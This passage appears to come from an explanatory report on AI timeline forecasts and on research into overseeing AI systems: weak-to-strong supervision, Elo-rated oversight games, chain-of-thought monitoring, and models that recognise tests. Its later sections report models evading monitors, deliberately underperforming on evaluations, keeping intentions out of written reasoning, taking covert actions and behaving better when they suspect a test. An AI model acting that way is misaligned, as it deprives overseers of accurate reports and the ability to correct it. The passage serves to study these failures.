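Armstrong and Sotala drew on research showing that experts' judgment is most reliable when the task repeats and they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, while AI researchers who predict HLMI will get it only once, possibly many years later.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from steady work from progress that needs a new idea. Managers can often estimate steady work fairly well, and Moore's law was predictable because thousands of engineers were making small improvements. But mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Researchers may be able to estimate how long human-level AI will take if it needs only more computers and more engineering, but their knowledge of current systems helps much less if it needs a new idea. Researchers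 also disagree about whether it does. In the Cybernews poll, 52 percent thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while about 46 percent thought that current methods were enough or might be.

AI researchers have tended to predict advances later than they happened. In 2016 they expected machines to be able to write a high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so in 2022. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. He found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, but had done better than superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events. He also found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

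This is reason to suspect that 2042 is too late, but not proof. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so the date depends on the most difficult one. Machines may write good software sooner than researchers expect, yet take longer than they expect to fix the plumbing in an old house for less than a plumber charges. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates, and argues that governments have to base decisions on some guess about the future, whether or not anyone surveys researchers.

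### Two numbers from the headlines

AIMultiple, a technology-research site, has received a lot of press coverage for its collection of more than 8,000 predictions about AGI and the singularity. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) puts the total at 9,800 by February 2026. A collection can only get that large by counting every respondent to big surveys. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 alone would supply 3,868 predictions, with some researchers counted more than once. The total therefore combines forecasts that use different definitions and that were made both before and after ChatGPT's release.

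The large total also gives a false impression of precision. If a typical forecast were wrong by 20 years and all the errors were independent, averaging 9,800 forecasts would reduce the error by a factor of about 99, to roughly ten weeks, and nobody can date AGI that precisely. The forecasters read the same papers and see the same products, so their errors are not independent, and averaging can't remove a mistake they all share. According to ABC Money's headline, Stanford researchers expect AGI in three years, but a table in the same article puts the consensus of academic researchers between 2040 and 2050.

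The other estimate comes from Translated, an Italian translation company. It found that the time professional translators needed to correct each word of machine translation fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2 seconds in 2022. Correcting another professional's work takes about 1 second a word. Extending the trend to 1 second gave a date before the end of the decade, which newspapers reported as the date of the singularity.

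The measurement is useful and draws on a very large amount of real work, but the predicted date depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The editing time reaches 1 second in about 2027 if it keeps falling by the same number of seconds each year, and in about 2031 if it keeps falling by the same percentage. Translators may also have become faster because their editing software improved or because they got used to correcting machine translations. Even a perfect translation program would only have matched people at translation, and it might be unable to design its own successor.

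## Forecasts that moved from decades to years

The AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task. By November 2026, several professional AI forecasters expected machines to take over one occupation, AI research, during 2027. Such forecasts usually come from explicit models of how AI develops, and their dates have moved a long way, both earlier and later.

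Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the most influential early model in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when people could afford a computer as powerful as the brain. Cotra instead estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI system, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

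Nobody knew how much computing the training would take, so Cotra used several biological comparisons. The low estimate was the computation a human brain does as a person grows up, 10²⁴ calculations (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years). The high estimate was all the computation nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ calculations. She weighted the comparisons, projected how prices, budgets and the efficiency of algorithms would change, and arrived at a 50 percent chance by about 2050.

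The weights matter a great deal because the low and high estimates are about 56 doublings apart. If the amount of training people could afford doubled every year, the two estimates would give dates about 56 years apart.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had come to think that a system able to automate AI research would qualify, since it could soon produce the other capabilities. She also thought that training on short tasks, which needs far less computing, might work. Part of the ten-year change therefore came from forecasting an earlier milestone.

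### Time horizons

Cotra had to guess how an AI system's training compares with a brain's. METR's "time horizon" starts instead from what AI systems can do. Any single test of AI soon becomes too easy to be informative, and a score on one test means nothing on the scale of another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this in 2025:

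1. Collect tasks, mostly in software, that range from a second's work to a full day's.
2. Measure how long each task takes a skilled person.
3. Run an AI model on the tasks and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes. It may also fail at ordinary office tasks that take a person an hour, which rarely come with complete instructions and a clear test of success.

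The horizon is much shorter if the model has to be reliable. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, it was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and put its 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. The 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.5 was 10.7 times its 80 percent horizon. If that ratio holds, reaching 80 percent on month-long tasks takes another 3.4 doublings. The table counts from March 2026.

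| Doubling time | Month-long tasks, 50% success | Month-long tasks, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 27 months (June 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 48 months (March 2030) |

All three doubling times come from real data. METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Several later estimates are close to four months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027.

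The starting point is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. The test can show that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours, but not reliably how much longer it is. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date in the table comes one doubling time earlier.

Even a correct extrapolation would predict only when AI could complete month-long tasks similar to METR's. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that people had misread the trend as confirming that AGI would arrive within five years, when if anything it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

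### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, a company automates its own research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Many readers nonetheless took the title as the group's central prediction.

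The scenario kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance before 2027, 25 percent in 2027, 20 percent in 2028, and spreads the remaining 45 percent thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 percent until 2028.

The group forecasts dates for a series of milestones. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system that does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The group now defines milestones by what a company would choose. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human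 researchers working without AI.

A company could pass either test and still want to keep its people. An accountancy firm might rather lose its junior staff than its spreadsheets, but still be much better off with both.

| Stated | Forecaster | Event | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | The group's model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
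| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |

In December 2025, improvements to the AI Futures Project's model moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025). The delay came mainly from a change in how the group represented the automation of AI research, not from any sign that AI was slowing down. Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article for the Japanese site @IT, gives the model's dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, but the group gives its modelling of research as the main reason.

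Three months later the forecasts moved back to earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list newer METR data among their reasons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80 percent time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The forecast depends on that judgment about what the job requires. Going from 27 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about twelve doublings. At a steady four months each, counting from Opus 4.5, they would take until the end of 2029. Kokotajlo had to expect the doublings to speed up to arrive at mid-2028.

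By August the group was looking for alternatives to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they tracked the uplift minus 1 and assumed that this number keeps doubling. An uplift of 1.5 would rise to 2, then 3, then 5. Their dates became only slightly earlier.

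### METR goes inside Anthropic

In the first half of 2026, outsiders found it hard to tell whether AI was already speeding up its own development. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought Mythos might mark the start of an acceleration. But Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute could have explained it.

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people investigated this from inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

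Most of the quantitative evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), so in one year the company had made about two years of progress at the old rate.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

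Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives further reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 percent higher than METR's baseline, for example, the ratio would be 1.6 instead of 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which answers Todd's main worry. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. This estimate is much less certain, because there are other possible causes, and METR thought some of them had probably contributed in late 2025.

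Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates of how much AI was helping them. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, twice their figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because making each employee twelve times as productive doesn't make the company twelve times as fast when they all still have to wait for experiments to finish.

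Cunningham and colleagues had calculated that a gain of about twelvefold would also make the loop self-sustaining with Opus 4.8, but the threshold rises with a model's score, and the staff were describing a newer model. METR found that researchers mostly used the AI as an assistant. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

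Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a real safety concern, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points where they would most want to see the data.

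Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors, so it had a reason to present the speed-up as large. But it had a reason to be cautious too, because crossing one of its own safety thresholds could bring costly obligations.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording is true of that figure, but most readers would have imagined something lower. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown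 calls, research group says*.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Six years earlier, her median estimate was that transformative AI was thirty years away.

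### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research is automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings, so the index depends on Claude's assessment of itself.

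The index is also hard to extrapolate. If the February share was exactly 1 percent, it doubled every five or six weeks, and at that pace it would have reached 100 percent in mid-November. If instead the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100 percent in early 2028. The last few percent may be the hardest, if they include deciding what to work on.

Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. His conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the new code is as concise. If AI takes twice as many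 lines to do the same job, eight times as much code does only four times as much work.

OpenAI rates its models for their ability to improve AI. In its 2025 framework, a "High" rating meant that a model helped researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have, compared with how they worked in 2024. According to *2027*, a post on therandomarchivist's personal blog, GPT-6.2 Astra received this rating in November 2026. If the blogger is right, OpenAI has rated the model a strong assistant, well short of a replacement for its researchers. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

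The same blogger quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that he expected the process to speed up Google's work further over the next year. Executives on an earnings call have reason to be optimistic, and neither man gave a measurement that outsiders could check.

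### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project moved its dates again because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

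They take METR's report to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. *AI 2027* has progress reaching that speed around April 2027, so the real acceleration seems to be five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland's forecast moved by much more than five months.

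The change was abrupt. Second Thoughts reported that when the forecasters graded their scenario earlier, they found that AI was providing only 17 percent of the speed-up they had predicted by then. They now tried several ways of estimating when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
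| Extend the recent rise in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extend the staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods are far from independent. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, and much of it from the same index. If Anthropic's scores exaggerate its progress, several of these dates are too early.

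The February date has another problem. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The forecasters selected the few simulated futures in which this happened and looked at what came next. That is sensible if the model is sound and something unlikely occurred, but such an unlikely result may also mean that the model is wrong, which would make those futures a poor guide. The forecasters looked for faults in their model and came to no firm conclusion.

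The update also depends on METR's central estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, with an overall speed-up of 1.3 and 80 percent of the increase due to AI, AI would contribute a factor of 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz, so that result would have surprised few people.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50 percent. If nobody slows down, though, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

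### Why the dates still differ by more than twenty years

Other forecasters give dates for different events. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, who helped devise the debate method, described a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months at the current pace. The forecasting site Metaculus collects dates from anyone who wants to take part, while the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a chosen panel.

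| Forecaster | Event | Middle date | Condition | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None given; possible within 6 to 12 months | Progress continues at its current pace | November 2026 |
| Clark | AI builds its successor alone | 2028 | None given | May 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None | July 2026 |
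| Metaculus | First general AI | October 2032 | None | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, in most occupations | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread. Metaculus has two dates, four years apart, for two different tests. The weaker test involves conversation, school mathematics, language puzzles and an old video game. The stronger one also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. The institute's demanding definition requires a commercial product that excels in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI company could have a superhuman AI researcher years before anyone sells such a product.

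But some of the disagreement is about how the world works, including whether AI research will keep speeding up. Suppose that a superhuman AI researcher is four years of progress away at the old pace. If Anthropic's pace stays at 1.9 times the old one, that progress will take 2.1 years. If the pace doubles every year from there because better AI does more of the research, it will take 1.3 years. The table shows the results for smaller and larger amounts of remaining work.

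| Work left, in years at the old pace | Pace falls back to the old one | Pace stays at 1.9 times | Pace doubles every year from 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 4 | 4 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 5.3 years | 2.2 years |

If people disagree fivefold about how much work is left, their dates will differ by less than eighteen months if they expect strong feedback, but by eight years if they expect the recent acceleration to fade. This is why one measurement of the pace moved the AI Futures Project's dates so far, and why it may hardly affect the forecast of someone who thinks the speed-up is temporary.

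There are good reasons to think AI progress might slow. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and compute, predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *METR Time Horizons* gives a specific reason for a slowdown. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because it began as a tiny part of their budgets.

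If reinforcement learning costs 1 unit and the rest of training costs 100, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost by 9 percent. The next tenfold increase raises it by 82 percent, and the one after that makes it five and a half times as large. Companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning this cheaply, though they may find other cheap improvements by then.

METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months. This counts against a sudden stop, but METR had changed its mind about this question several times during the assessment and was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so Ord and others can't respond to it in detail.

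In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He noted that the models' performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat, when one would expect it to rise if they were about to take over the research. The usual reply is that released models lag behind the ones inside the companies. Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, argues that the acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are counted. This answers critics who look at public test scores, but it is a weaker answer to Naam's point about real research, because METR's main index measures well-specified tasks, which do not include choosing a promising research question.

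Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that learns mainly from text doesn't acquire even a young child's understanding of the physical world. He co-founded a company that pursues a different approach, so he too has a commercial interest in his forecast.

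LeCun's argument is strongest against predicted dates for AGI in the full sense, which includes physical tasks such as plumbing and assembling a model car. But AI research happens mostly on computers, and a language model might automate a lot of it without the physical knowledge those tasks require. If LeCun is right that a new idea is missing, automated researchers might find it sooner than people would. They might also spend years making language models more efficient, because companies can measure that kind of progress.

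## How well people can still monitor AI systems: the measurements

If an AI system takes over AI research in 2027, its overseers will be worse than it is at the work they are supposed to check. Nobody can test that situation yet, so researchers study approximations of it. In some experiments, a small AI model supervises a larger one. In others, a monitor checks a current model's output for misbehavior.

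### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, let a small model play the part of people and a large one the part of a superhuman machine. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure, which later researchers have adopted:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
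2. Let the supervisor label new questions, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling, the best the student could have done.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied every one of its supervisor's mistakes would also score 60 percent, for a PGR of 0.

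A student model can outperform its teacher because it learned most of what it knows before the teacher began training it. Similarly, someone who relies on a phrase book and hires a fluent Italian speaker only has to convey that he wants translations. She won't start making his mistakes unless she concludes that he wants them.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. Once they changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, it did about as well as GPT-3.5. When students were trained to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, they recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This result is more worrying because companies use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well.

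The recovered share (PGR) also depends on the performance gap between the two models. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on OpenAI's image-recognition benchmark, PGR was high when the supervisor was nearly as good as the ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened, with no point at which supervision suddenly stopped working. A lower PGR can still accompany a larger gain over the supervisor. With a ceiling of 74 percent, a student gains three points over a 70 percent supervisor at a PGR of 0.75, and six points over a 50 percent supervisor at a PGR of 0.25. But the student with the weaker supervisor still ends up at 56 percent instead of 73.

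*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the limits come from the supervisor's quality and from what the training rewards. If the student model trains for too long on the weak supervisor's labels, it starts to learn the errors in them. This could be a bigger problem with human supervisors than with small models, because a large model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may imitate human mistakes particularly easily.

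These experiments also included no students that tried to mislead their supervisors. They are good evidence that weak supervision can bring out abilities a model already has, but they provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would notice a model working against it.

### AI systems that improve the supervision

The best evidence that AI can extend oversight uses the same measure. In 2026 Anthropic had AI systems try to improve weak-to-strong training, and reported that they closed 97 percent of the gap, while two of its researchers had closed 23 percent. If the supervisor scored 60 percent and the ceiling were 90, the student would score 89 percent with the AI systems' methods and 67 percent with the researchers'. The AI systems' methods did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models.

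The problem suited machines unusually well because people already knew the correct answers to the test questions. The AI systems could try one idea after another and see the score each time, and people could use the same scoring to check the final result without following the reasoning behind it. But a method that wins such a search may work only on the models and data it was tried on, which would explain the trouble with larger models. And when a machine knows more than anyone, nobody has the correct answers needed to score its work.

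A jump from 23 to 97 percent is unlikely to be luck, though this is one company's account of its own work.

### Oversight as a contest

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, adds an opponent. He and his co-authors treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system that is trying to get past it, and rate both sides on the Elo scale that chess players use. Under the usual formula, a player who is D points weaker can expect to win this share of the games:

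1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for each oversight game. As general ability rises, the rating for a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then climbs in a straight line, then flattens again once more ability no longer helps. The slope of the straight line measures how much the rating for that game rises with general ability.

There were four games. In Mafia, a party game, players try to work out which of them is secretly a killer. In Debate, the two sides argue for different answers. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a deliberate flaw in a program, and Wargames is set in a simulated conflict. The table gives the overseer's success rate when the other side's general rating is 400 points higher.

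| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent, and in two of the games the overseer did hardly better than that. Debate looks far more promising, as Irving and his colleagues had hoped, but part of its advantage is that a judge who guessed at random between one right answer and one wrong one would be right half the time.

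These rates are for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Every step has to succeed. The next table uses the chess formula to show when this helps. It splits a 400-point gap into equal steps, first for a fair game and then for one whose rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage.

| Steps | Fair game | Overseer has a 400-point advantage |
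|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% |

When the overseer and the system being overseen are equally likely to win, adding steps of oversight only adds chances to fail. When the overseer has an advantage, two steps are better than one, but eight are worse. Nesting oversight in more steps therefore can't fix a method that favours the system being overseen.

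Engels and his co-authors also find that success rates fall further when the overseen system is more than 400 points ahead. The decline is gradual here too, so any "threshold" would be a success rate that someone had judged too low.

The games may make oversight look too hard, because the opponent always tries to win, whereas most AI systems usually do what someone asked. An overseer may also get many chances to catch sabotage. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of detection, the overseer will catch at least one of twenty attempts 88 percent of the time, but a system that needs only one attempt will escape detection 90 percent of the time. The games may also make oversight look too easy, because both players know that a game is under way, whereas a real system could wait until nobody was suspicious.

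### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, and this gives overseers an advantage that the chess formula does not include.

A language model produces text one small piece at a time and can do only a limited number of calculation steps for each piece. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Similarly, most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,829 times 7,316, and anyone who can see the paper can follow the work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes earlier findings that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning in this way.

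Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Their forty or so co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The opportunity is fragile because companies do not have to build models that think in words. A new design could let a model pass long lists of numbers to itself instead. Changes in training could also make the text less reliable. For example, if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

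Whether a monitor can use a model's reasoning depends on its legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and its coverage (whether it includes everything that led to the answer). Suppose a model recommends a supplier and writes a clear comparison of prices, but the real reason was an instruction hidden in one of the bids. This reasoning is legible, but its coverage is poor because it omits the instruction. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes having another language model grade both qualities, which is easy enough to do regularly.

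Even excellent scores would not rule out harm that a model could do without writing down its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that a developer who relies on this kind of monitoring must also show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought. It says that making this case robustly would require significant technical work.

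### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. The system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease appeared at most output lengths.

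*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the card's two test conditions. In the non-adversarial tests, OpenAI does nothing to change the signals the model gives. In the adversarial tests, it gives the model an incentive to evade the monitors. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to commit certain acts of sabotage.

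Astra also has much more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on OpenAI's test of this ability, against 16.1 percent for Sol. The rise makes monitoring harder, though Forkast describes it as an improvement, because a model with more of this control is better able to keep signs of misbehavior out of the reasoning that monitors read.

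OpenAI gives several reasons not to overinterpret this. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, so the model can probably evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the worrying findings come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

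The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 90 percent of them, giving 90 flags. Astra would get 45 flags if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitor still caught 90 percent, or if it misbehaved in 100 and the monitor caught only 45 percent. A real improvement in behaviour is the more likely explanation, because OpenAI's monitors check the model's actions as well as its reasoning and could catch much of the misbehaviour even when its reasoning reveals less. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model becomes harder to monitor.

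It isn't clear why Astra's monitorability fell. Astra is more capable than Sol and also has a different design, so comparing the two can't show how much of the fall is due to either difference. Astra's design, the looped Transformer, sends information through the same layers of the network repeatedly before producing each piece of text, which allows more thinking between the written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by the design's effect on Astra, since other companies might take the design further until nobody could read the reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

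*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be inadequate for OpenAI's current use of it. The forecast is based on a short trend, but OpenAI itself concluded that it needs ways to audit models that don't depend on their written reasoning.

### Models that recognise a test

Another way to oversee a model is to put it in a tempting situation and see what it does. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and models increasingly recognise tests.

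In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as withholding information from users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they thought they were. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested.

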